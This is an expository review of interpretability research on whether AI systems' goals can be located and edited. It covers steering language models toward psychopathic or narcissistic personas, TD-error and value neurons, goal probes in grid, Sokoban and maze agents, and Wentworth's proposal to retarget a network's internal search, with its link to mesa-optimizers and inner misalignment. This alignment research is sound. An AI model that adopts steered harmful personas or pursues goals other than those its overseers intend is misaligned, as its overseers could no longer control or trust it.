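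Suppose steering does change the prior. In ridge regression, a prior was equivalent to a penalty in the loss, and the term am can similarly be treated as a bonus for one of two hypotheses. In this formal sense, steering would change part of the learner's score, but not the set of hypotheses or how the learner scores any example. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that agreed with the persona, so their data don't show how a steered model weighs evidence against the persona.

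The researchers tested one task that is closer to fitting new targets. The model had to classify the sentiment of financial news with the labels switched, so that "positive" might mean neutral. They steered between the ordinary and the switched labels, and the equation fitted with a correlation of 0.96. The model needed many more examples for this task than for the personas. Even here, the vector encodes a particular set of switched labels, and adding it makes the model more likely to use that set but doesn't change how the model learns from labels.

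Steering worked only within limits. The equation held for m between −3 and 3 for personas such as the psychopathic and narcissistic ones, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilistic ones. With stronger steering, the probability drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. A model in that state fails the competence control because it no longer learns from examples. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

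Bigelow and colleagues also found that a steering vector computed from prompts with many examples was weaker than one computed from a single question when both were scaled to the same length. This fits poorly with the idea that examples and steering act on the same internal belief, which implies that the vector from many examples should work at least as well. The researchers have no explanation for this yet.

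### Changing the examples instead

An experimenter can also redirect an in-context learner without touching its activations, by adding examples of a new task to the prompt. The old examples stay in the context, and *When Context Sticks* tested how much they interfere, using small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions of two variables. The linear functions were weighted sums of the inputs, and the quadratic functions were weighted sums of their squares. Each training sequence contained only one function. At test time, the researchers switched from one kind to the other mid-sequence, with up to 20 examples on each side of the switch.

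The old task continued to affect the predictions. The more linear examples came before the switch, the worse the quadratic predictions were. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the last. Recovery was fastest in networks trained first on linear functions and then on the target kind of function, and slowest in networks trained on both kinds in random order.

A learner that fitted one quadratic rule to the whole context would behave similarly. The inputs are symmetric around zero, so the linear examples contain no quadratic trend on average and pull the fitted weights towards zero. After 10 linear examples, 10 quadratic ones would bring the weights to about half their true size, and 20 to about two thirds. This can't be the whole explanation, because training order affected recovery and the calculation doesn't depend on it.

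The interference could also occur because the network has inferred the wrong kind of function. It would then keep treating the data as linear until enough quadratic examples outweighed the earlier linear ones, much as a language model needs many examples to adopt an unlikely persona. Both explanations predict that more linear examples cause more interference, so experiments that change only the prompt can't easily distinguish them.

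Editing the activations could show why a network adapts slowly when the examples in its context switch to a quadratic function. Suppose an experimenter found the network's estimate of the function type and set it to "quadratic" just after the switch. If a wrong estimate caused the delay, the network should then predict well after a few quadratic examples. If the network was still fitting its rule to the old examples, the error should persist until the experimenter also removed those examples from the fit.

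## Can the reward that drives in-context reinforcement learning be found and changed?

In *reinforcement learning*, a learner tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each one, and must work out which actions bring the most reward. In in-context reinforcement learning, a model does this within a single prompt that lists past actions and their rewards. Unlike a regression label, which gives the right output, a reward of 6 doesn't show whether another action would have brought 9.

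Reward is also closer to a goal in the outside world than a label is. The line-fitting transformer in the heating example has no preference between 5 and 50 degrees, but a competent reinforcement learner chooses actions that bring higher rewards. If researchers could find and replace the reward inside a network, they might change what the learner tries to bring about.

### One step of Q-learning

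*Q-learning* keeps a *value* Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward the learner expects if it takes action a and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it computes the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error,

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. It then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate.

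Suppose the learner picks left, reaches a state with an apple, picks right and gets 10 points. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The error for picking right is 10 − 0 = 10, so the value of picking right rises to 5. When the learner picks left again, it gets no points, but it reaches a state that is now worth 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of picking left rises to 2.25.

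Here r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the in-context target, Q is the in-context estimate and δ is the residual. Only the reward r in the target comes from outside the learner. The rest depends on the learner's own estimates, so the target changes as the learner improves.

Editing the values, the TD error and the rewards has different effects. Say button A pays 10, button B pays 2, and the learner's values match these payments. If an experimenter raises the value of B to 12, the learner presses B, gets 2, lowers the value to 7 and goes back to A. If the experimenter instead holds the TD error at 0, the values freeze and the learner keeps pressing A even after A stops paying. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the learned values −10 for A and −2 for B, so the learner presses B. If B then starts to pay 20, its value falls to −11 and the learner switches to A. Of these edits, only reversing the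 rewards retargets the learner, which still learns but now seeks low payments.

Reversing the sign of the TD error is not a substitute for reversing the sign of the reward. If a button gives a reward of 10 and its estimated value starts at 0, reversing the reward moves the estimate to −5, −7.5 and −8.75, approaching −10. Reversing the error moves it to −5, −12.5 and −23.75, and it keeps falling. An experimenter who has found a TD error therefore still needs to find the reward used to compute it.

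### Where the reward enters in theory

A single linear attention layer can perform a similar update. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, gave the weights for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the best one. They describe each state and action by a list of features φ and estimate its value as w·φ. Each column of the input contains one step of experience, made up of the features φ, the next step's features φ⁺ multiplied by γ, and the reward r. A final column contains the number 1 and the current weights w. The attention score between the final column and a step is

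1 × r + γw·φ⁺ − w·φ,

which is the TD error. The layer multiplies each step's features by this score, averages the results and adds α times the average to w.

This formula suggests that the layer could be retargeted by changing the 1 in the final column. That entry only multiplies the rewards, so setting it to −1 would reverse the sign of every reward and leave the rest of the update intact. For a single step with φ = 1, φ⁺ = 0, w = 0, α = 0.5 and a reward of 10, w would move to −5 instead of 5. But changing the 1 can only rescale or reverse the existing reward. To make the learner seek apples regardless of points, an experimenter would have to rewrite the reward at each step.

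The edit should also work in a trained layer. Liang and Lai trained one on 5,000 random decision problems to reproduce SARSA's updates, and its relevant weights reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 with those of the construction. On 100 new problems, its results stayed close to SARSA's. They proved convergence only for starting weights near the solution, and a single head with softmax attention did not match SARSA.

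The layer outputs only w. Ordinary code outside the layer usually picks the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. If this code picked the action with the lowest value instead, the system would seek low rewards without any change to the network. So part of what makes the system pursue reward is outside the transformer.

A *decision-pretrained transformer* chooses the action itself. Researchers train it on records of actions and rewards from many problems, and label each record with the best action for that problem. In the simplest problems, called *bandits*, each action gives a random reward that varies around a fixed average for that action. Each token in the prompt combines an action with its reward. The labels also depend on reward, because the best action is the one with the highest average reward. If the labels were the worst actions instead, the same prompts would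 train the network to choose actions with low rewards. The rewards in the prompt are evidence about which action is best, while training puts the preference for the best action into the weights, so changing a reward in the prompt changes only the evidence.

Earlier theory predicted that such a network, given enough data and capacity, would perform *posterior sampling*, which means drawing one guess about the averages from its posterior and taking the action that is best under that guess. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on three kinds of bandit in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* If rewards are normally distributed with a known variance, a posterior sampler needs only the number of trials and the total reward for each action, so it should act the same whether an action's rewards were 1 then 5, 5 then 1, or 3 both times. In every test, the network's action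 probabilities changed when the researchers sorted the rewards. The probabilities also changed when they replaced rewards with values scattered around their average.

A posterior sampler's action probabilities must also stay the same, on average, as it generates its own future evidence and updates on it. Chen and colleagues built two variants that can generate this evidence because they predict rewards as well as actions. One variant violated the condition in every test and the other in all but two, even in settings where they performed about as well as Thompson sampling, the standard posterior sampler for bandits. Each test used 5,000 sampled problems or continuations, so even small deviations could produce a clear rejection. The network still responded to the replaced rewards after it was made insensitive to order.

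These results make the estimate harder to edit, because a count and a total for each action don't capture everything the network takes from the rewards. Overwriting a stored average might leave the rewards' other effects intact. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a transformer trained on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. Its strategy fitted neither standard *model-free* learning, such as Q-learning, nor *model-based* planning, which works out the consequences of actions from a model of the environment. The network stored intermediate results at the tokens for past experience and used them when making decisions, by which point the reward may no longer be a separate quantity.

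### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the quantities that Q-learning computes inside Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. Each episode of their main task has two left-or-right choices. The first leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points, and the second earns points and ends the episode. The prompt tells the model to get as many points as possible. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. It scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

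Q-learning fit Llama's choices better than a version that ignores future rewards (γ = 0), with negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864 respectively (lower is better). If these scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the actual choice a typical probability of 55%, compared with 54% for the γ = 0 version and 50% for guessing. The comparison favours a learner that looks ahead, but neither model predicts single choices well.

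Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks, using the same tool that earlier split task vectors into features. They compared every feature with the TD errors of a Q-learning model. The best match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Both the feature and the TD error jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the choices halfway through a game. The correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and it was the highest among thousands of features.

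Next, they set this feature to 0 before each choice. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices became less like those of a Q-learner. Setting the least correlated feature in the same block to 0 did not have this effect on its choices. When they clamped the TD feature at −10 in another test, features in later blocks correlated less with Q-values and TD errors.

These edits show that the feature matters for learning, but none of them made Llama pursue a different reward. If the feature is the TD error, setting it to 0 should stop the values from updating. Holding it at −10 should lower the value of every action Llama takes, regardless of the reward that follows. The autoencoder sets negative features to zero, so no prompt could produce a value of −10. All these edits remove information about which choice earned more reward, and a learner needs that information to pursue any reward.

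In the second task, Q-learning agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid, losing a point for each step and gaining one for reaching the goal. Llama had to predict their moves. Its predictions were worse when the prompt contained random rewards, so it used the rewards. Swapping the plus and minus signs hurt its predictions less than removing the rewards did. An agent that maximized the swapped rewards would have avoided the goal, while the real agents still headed for it. Llama therefore seems to have used the rewards to help model the agents' behaviour, without adopting the printed rewards as its own goal. These controls changed only the prompt. When the researchers instead changed the activations, by switching off four features that correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' TD errors, Llama's predictions became much worse. Switching off weakly correlated features made little difference.

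The third task had no rewards. Llama was given a random walk through a graph of 15 words, each linked to four others, and predicted the next word. Its accuracy reached 24.3%, close to the maximum of 25%. Temporal-difference (TD) learning can also estimate how often each word will appear in the future, and features in Llama correlated with the errors of such a learner at up to 0.60. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered accuracy to 18.9%. The features in this task track errors in predicting words, so finding a TD error in a model doesn't show that the model optimizes for reward.

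Editing TD errors could still change the goal in some tasks. Adding a constant to every TD error is equivalent to adding it to every reward. In the apple-and-orange task, every episode has two choices, so all routes gain equally and the best one stays the same. In the grid, adding 2 would make each step worth +1 and the goal worth +3. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, an agent would then earn more by wandering forever than by reaching the goal. Demircan and colleagues did not try this edit, and testing it would require a model that chooses its own moves.

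### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for values and TD errors in models solving mathematics problems. The prompt contains no rewards, so this is not in-context reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from it.

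The researchers trained a small probe to predict this value from one layer's activations, then removed the inputs the probe weighted least. Less than 1% of the inputs were enough, and the researchers call these *value neurons*. Before the model had written anything, predictions from these neurons ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

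Xu and colleagues describe *dopamine neurons*, named after brain cells that signal unexpected rewards, whose activity follows changes in value from one paragraph of a solution to the next. To measure these changes, they had the model complete each partial solution several times. If 40% of the completions are correct before a paragraph and 80% after it, the change in value, or TD error, is about 0.4. They then used the probe's predictions to choose among four continuations at each paragraph. This raised average accuracy from 66.1% with random choices to 72.3%, though the search program outside the model supplied the preference for high scores.

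To test whether the value neurons affect the model, they set the top 1% in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero. In four early layers, this cut accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6% on average. For layer 2, they also tested other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type | Unedited | Value neurons at zero |
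|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues take the contrast between reasoning and recall as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward, but it could also arise because long solutions are more fragile than short answers. If the damage caused an error in 1% of steps, a 100-step solution would be free of errors only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, compared with 99% for a one-step answer. They also warn that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and they call their causal evidence preliminary.

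Even if the interpretation is right, value neurons encode expected correctness, not the reward itself, and the researchers set the standard for what counts as correct. A model could predict its success accurately without preferring success to failure, and raising the predicted chance of success might only make the model overconfident. Editing the objective would require changing which answers the model works towards, but these experiments only removed the prediction.

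### Moving the goal on a map

A prompt can also state the goal directly instead of rewarding progress towards it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a grid written as text. The grid marks the model's position with A, the goal with G and the walls with #, and the model has to choose its next move. Moving the G in the prompt redirects the model. The researchers asked whether the goal can also be identified in the model's activations.

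A non-linear probe trained on activations from just before the model began to reason classified the contents of about 70% of cells correctly and placed the goal less than two cells from its true position on average. On 11-by-11 grids, it reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. This gap is a bad sign for steering, which works best when a simple direction represents the goal. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to decode and the next move was easier to decode. The decoded maps relate to behaviour, because 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on them. But the moves were optimal even more often on the real grid, so the comparison doesn't establish that the model used the decoded map.

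Arghal and colleagues used the patching experiment to test causation. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, and kept only pairs that had no optimal move in common and where the model chose correctly on both grids. Then they copied activations from one run into the other at four places: all the grid tokens, only the tokens of the changed cells, the end of the prompt, and the end of the reasoning.

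Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Patching all layers together did change it, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer, according to the paper's main text. In all 144 control runs, the move stayed the same, as it should have, so the patches did not simply damage the model.

The successful patches don't isolate a goal. Replacing the grid tokens in every layer gives later tokens almost the same information as a prompt with a different grid. Replacing the last token before the answer in every layer may just transfer the move the model has already chosen. In some pairs, only the agent had moved, so the goal was the same in both prompts. The failure of single-layer patches is also hard to interpret. The information could be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, but if the original reasoning was still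 in the context, the model could also have read its planned move there.

A real change of goal should last beyond one move. After a single edit, the model should head for the new location from different starting points and go around new walls. It should also ignore distractions, which the unedited model did not always do. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to plan their own moves may represent goals differently from a language model that reads a map.

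### Editing the scores in a prompt

The most direct place to look for an in-context reward is the text that states it. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gave Qwen3-32B a series of its own creative-writing attempts, each with a score of 1 or 10. Many attention heads attended more to the high-scoring attempts, and others more to the low-scoring ones. The heads may have responded to differences in the writing that correlated with the scores, rather than to the scores themselves.

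*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) went further and edited activations at the score tokens. Its prompts give several answers to one question, each with a score. The paper compares how the model responds to these scores with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward. It measured how strongly an answer's score correlated with the change in that answer's probability, then zeroed the score-token activations one layer at a time. Zeroing them in early layers reduced the correlation little, while zeroing them in late layers reduced it most. Of the experiments on language models described here, this one comes closest to locating the reward, but it only removes the scores and doesn't replace them with different ones.

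Researchers have found signals related to reward and disrupted them, but none of these experiments replaced the reward with a new one that the model then learned to pursue. A replacement would be easy to try at the score tokens. With scores from 1 to 10, an experimenter could replace the activations for each score with those for 11 minus that score, so that a printed 9 gets the activations for a 2. If the model then favoured answers with low printed scores, and did the same with newly scored answers, the edit would have reversed its reward.

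That would not show whether the edit had changed the evidence or the preference. The experimenter could test this by prompting the edited model for the score an answer received. If the model outputs 2 for an answer marked 9, the edit has changed the score it reads, which has the same effect as rewriting the prompt. If it outputs 9 and still favours answers with low scores, the edit has changed how it uses the scores, which is much closer to changing a goal.

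## What do the steering results imply for retargetable search?

Some alignment researchers hope to use edits like these to choose what an AI system pursues. If a trained network contained a search process that took its goal as an input, engineers could replace that input with a goal of their own. The experiments on in-context learners did not test retargetable search directly, so applying their results to it requires some argument.

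### The proposal

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls the idea "Just Retarget the Search" and bases it on two assumptions. One is a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, according to which different learning systems arrive at many of the same concepts. An AI would then have an internal concept that matches, for example, what its user intends. The other is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network, for the reasons Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting mesa-optimizers. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers would then:

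1. find the AI's internal concept for the target they want it to pursue,
2. find the internal search process, and
3. set the input of that process, or rewire it, so that it searches for ways to achieve the target.

Alignment researchers distinguish *outer alignment*, which means choosing a good target, from *inner alignment*, which means getting the trained system to pursue that target. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which might pursue red objects instead of doors, illustrates inner misalignment. Wentworth claims his proposal eliminates the inner problem, because engineers would set the objective directly instead of hoping training instilled it. How to choose the target remains unsolved, and he wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

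Wentworth also thinks engineers would probably have to compose the target out of the AI's concepts, because they might not find it ready-made. He expects they would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting while it was only partly formed. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway, but this holds only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search.

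### Why might training produce a general-purpose search?

Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. The process can narrow the options one decision at a time, without listing and scoring whole plans. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket might first look for a free hour, then pick a shop near wherever they will be, and work out the exact route later. Each decision rules out a huge number of plans the person never considers.

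The argument for expecting training to produce retargetable search is that such search is compact. If a procedure needs few parameters, the others can vary freely, so many settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. When the training tasks are varied, one planner that accepts many goals is more compact than a separate routine for each goal.

Search is also recursive. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for a route to San Francisco and then for a route from there to Seattle. It can use the same procedure for both if the procedure accepts any start and destination. So a search that accepts many goals is useful even to a system with only one final goal.

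Wentworth's evidence that such a process can exist comes from people. One of his acquaintances had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The acquaintance did most of his tasks only once, so he can't have had a specialised routine for each.

### Heuristics built for one goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems we care about will work this way. He regarded retargetable search as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He also thought that search takes too much computation, since a model that can perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever produced those candidates. If all ten are ways to win a chess game, giving the model a new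 preference for keeping pawns can only make it choose the winning plan that keeps the most pawns.

Another commenter, Mark Xu, made the same point with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized *heuristics*, shortcuts for judging which moves deserve attention. Suppose someone wanted Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. The search could serve the new goal, but the heuristics would not suit it because they estimate whether a move helps to win. Its tables of solved endgames would also be useless, because they were computed for winning. Xu thought finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require a separate learning process.

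Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own heuristics by *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints. A maze without walls is easy to solve, and the straight-line distance to the exit then indicates which squares look promising in the real maze. If the exit is at (4, 5), the distance from the square (1, 1) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the exit moves to (1, 3), the same formula gives 2. The exit's position is an input to this heuristic, so changing the goal also updates the heuristic.

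A program could instead store a table of the exact number of steps from each square to the exit at (4, 5), accounting for walls. It would never explore a dead end, so it would be faster than a search guided by straight-line distance. But if the exit moved, the table would still lead to the old one. Wentworth and Xu disagree about which kind of heuristic a trained network would mostly contain.

Wentworth argues that useful heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with little free time, finding a free hour first is a good way to plan a meeting, a workout or a visit to the cinema. Xu expects specialised heuristics to make a system so many times faster that general methods can't compete. He compares random sorting, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to put ten different items in order, with quicksort, a standard algorithm that needs about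 two dozen comparisons. But quicksort also fits Wentworth's argument, because the same program can sort names alphabetically or by length if it is given a different comparison rule.

Another dispute was about how well a retargeted system would have to perform. One commenter thought the systems that pose most of the risk would be general rather than specialised. Xu answered that general systems, like people, can still be much better at some tasks than at others. A system retargeted to human values might therefore lose out to unedited systems. The reply was that if engineers could retarget all the relevant systems, it might be enough for those systems to pursue a good target inefficiently.

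Another reason Shah preferred other alignment methods is that some of them still help when interpretability tools are poor. In *debate*, for example, two AIs argue in front of a judge. One could point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody could locate a search process in either of them. Another commenter suggested that detecting a search and its target would be valuable even if no one could edit them, because developers could then retrain the model until the target was right.

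### Which search would engineers retarget?

Shah and Wentworth turned out to have different systems in mind. Shah had assumed that the whole AI is one search with one permanent goal, in which case training would be likely to fill it with heuristics for that goal. Wentworth had imagined a system that uses search as a subroutine, sending it one problem after another. Shah found it unclear what retargeting would mean in that system, since another part selects the problems. He asked why training hadn't already replaced that part with a fixed concept of reward, if engineers could replace it with a fixed concept of human values.

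Wentworth's answer was to retarget only the "outermost call", the search for a way to achieve the system's overall goal, and to let the searches within it keep their own goals. If an engineer redirected the route planner to Denver by changing the destination in every call, its search for a route to Las Vegas, a stop on the way, would also return a route to Denver. Shah agreed that a trained network could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail in it. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller role. He also asked where the concepts would be in such a system.

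Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about people. Shah didn't think anyone could easily retarget an adult's search, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought retargeting would basically work but would produce something quite unlike a human, because most people spend little of their time searching for ways to achieve a goal.

### Changing a Sokoban agent's route

Networks that learn to plan provide more direct evidence than this exchange. In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine DRC, a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of what its moves do. It has three layers that run three times per move. Their activations form a grid that matches the board, so each square has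 its own vector in each layer.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. They then used the probes' vectors to edit the agent's plan in levels that had a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk the route, and in others it had to push a box along it. They designed 25 levels of each type and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection.

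At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar length from untrained probes:

| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: trained vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
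|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for the agent's route varied widely around the random averages, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points between the five sets of random vectors, so some sets must have worked fairly well. These levels offer only two sensible routes, and disrupting the short one may often be enough to send the agent along the other.

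The goal stayed the same in these experiments, because the agent succeeded only if it put every box on a target. The "never" vectors worked much like extra walls. But the researchers only blocked the short route and specified the beginning of the long one, and the network worked out the rest. This suggests that it contains a planning process that can incorporate outside constraints and still reach its usual goal.

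Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult levels from a standard collection. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent's action changed as intended in 49.3% of cases. Some of the directions they tried would have got the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. Edits to the next target, which resembles a goal more than a direction does, succeeded in only 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. The next-target probe was also much less accurate than the box-direction probe, so its vector may have been poorly suited to editing.

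When the researchers stopped forcing a worse plan on the agent, it usually found a better one and followed it. By the new-example test, the network behaves like a learner that recomputes an overwritten answer from the context. It evaluated the edited plan by its old standard, so the edit hadn't changed that standard.

### Where is the Sokoban agent's goal?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced how the network builds its plans and found that individual channels hold planned moves. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from there. Editing the box channels made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of cases.

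The plan grows from both ends. Some weights start a path at each box and each target, and others extend these paths by about one square per computation. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The two papers, which share several authors, differ on whether this counts as search. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because the researchers could find no value attached to each plan. The 2025 paper argues that the path activations are the values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the path with the highest activation. It therefore presents the network as proof that goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist. If the 2025 paper is right, the plan and its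 score are the same numbers, so editing one also edits the other.

Some of the network's objective is in its activations, where several channels track the positions of the targets, but its preference for short routes is in the weights. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet the path activations do not record how long a path is. The network usually chooses short routes because they take fewer computations to complete. To confirm this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter path.

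An engineer could perhaps send a box to a new square by making the network represent a target there. This would retarget the search, but only among goals of the form "put the boxes on these squares". There seems to be no activation an engineer could edit to make the agent prefer long routes or leave the boxes alone.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect an agent to places of their choice. The agent was a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

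The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese. They replaced the activations of these channels with activations from other mazes. At the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

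Next they removed the cheese and raised one of 32,768 activations, at the point in a channel's grid that corresponds to a chosen square. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each correct move on the way to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These figures describe a typical single step. If the probability were 0.695 at every step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 0.695¹⁰ ≈ 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. The edits improved the agent's chances at every distance from its usual path to the top right, but squares far from that path remained hard to reach. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

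Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations retargetable. But the edit may have changed only the network's representation of where the cheese is, while the agent still sought cheese. Their other results fit this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the vector represented how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more, but it didn't.

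The researchers also made a vector for the top-right corner, which might change the balance between the agent's two goals. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the corner less attractive. They computed the vector by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could reach a point higher up, so it may only encode that such a path exists.

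### What do in-context learners add?

In all these networks, the parts of the problem that varied during training tended to become inputs, while the parts that stayed the same ended up in the weights. Sokoban targets are in different places in each level, and the network holds their positions in its activations. The penalty per step never changed, and the resulting preference is in the weights. The cheese was always near the top right, and the agent learned to go there even when there was no cheese. Regression transformers received new examples in every prompt but always trained on squared error. When the noise varied between prompts, the amount of shrinkage came to depend on the context. This pattern comes from a few small networks and may not generalize, but Wentworth's argument from compactness would predict it.

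A successful edit of the in-context targets is modest evidence for his hypothesis. A linear attention layer that performs gradient descent meets a narrow version of his definition, because it fits whatever targets it receives, including edited ones. But the range of problems it solves is tiny compared with planning, and its inputs don't include the rule for scoring a fit.

Edits to the estimate are weaker evidence for retargetable search. A task vector or an edited belief replaces what the process has worked out, much as the Sokoban edits replaced part of a route. These edits do show that networks can have internal variables that people can overwrite and that later layers then use on many different inputs, which the proposal also needs. In the persona experiments, steering also acted like a change of prior, shifting a language model's behaviour without stopping it from learning.

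But a network with no general search could have such variables too. Suppose the chance of finding a working task vector is 90% in a model with retargetable search and 80% in a model with only a large collection of learned procedures. Finding one would then multiply the odds in favour of search by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but it's hard to see why the two true probabilities should differ from each other much more, since an inserted vector could select a learned procedure without any search.

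The location of the loss is evidence against easy retargeting. As nostalgebraist argued about the trained transformers, a network can minimize squared error competently and still have no place to write a different loss. So even if a network optimizes one thing, it doesn't follow that an engineer could make it optimize another by setting an input.

This doesn't refute Wentworth's argument, because he expects a retargetable search when training presents many different problems, and the regression transformers were trained on only one loss. But a system's overall goal may also stay fixed throughout training. Its subgoals change constantly, so a search that accepts many subgoals would be useful. If training always rewards the same final outcome, though, the network could build that outcome into its weights, as the regression transformers did with squared error. The search would then accept almost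 any subgoal but not a new overall goal, and the proposal depends on changing the overall goal.

Wentworth could answer that a compact network would use one search routine at every level. The routine would then take even a fixed goal as an input, which an engineer could replace. This is plausible, but it assumes that training did not build a separate, faster mechanism for the one goal that is always present.

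Engineers could also edit the weights, which step 3 of the proposal allows. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, when before it had failed on any larger than 15 by 15. That edit strengthened an existing process, whereas an absolute-error loss would require an operation that the linear attention layer lacks.

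### Why is failed steering weak evidence against search?

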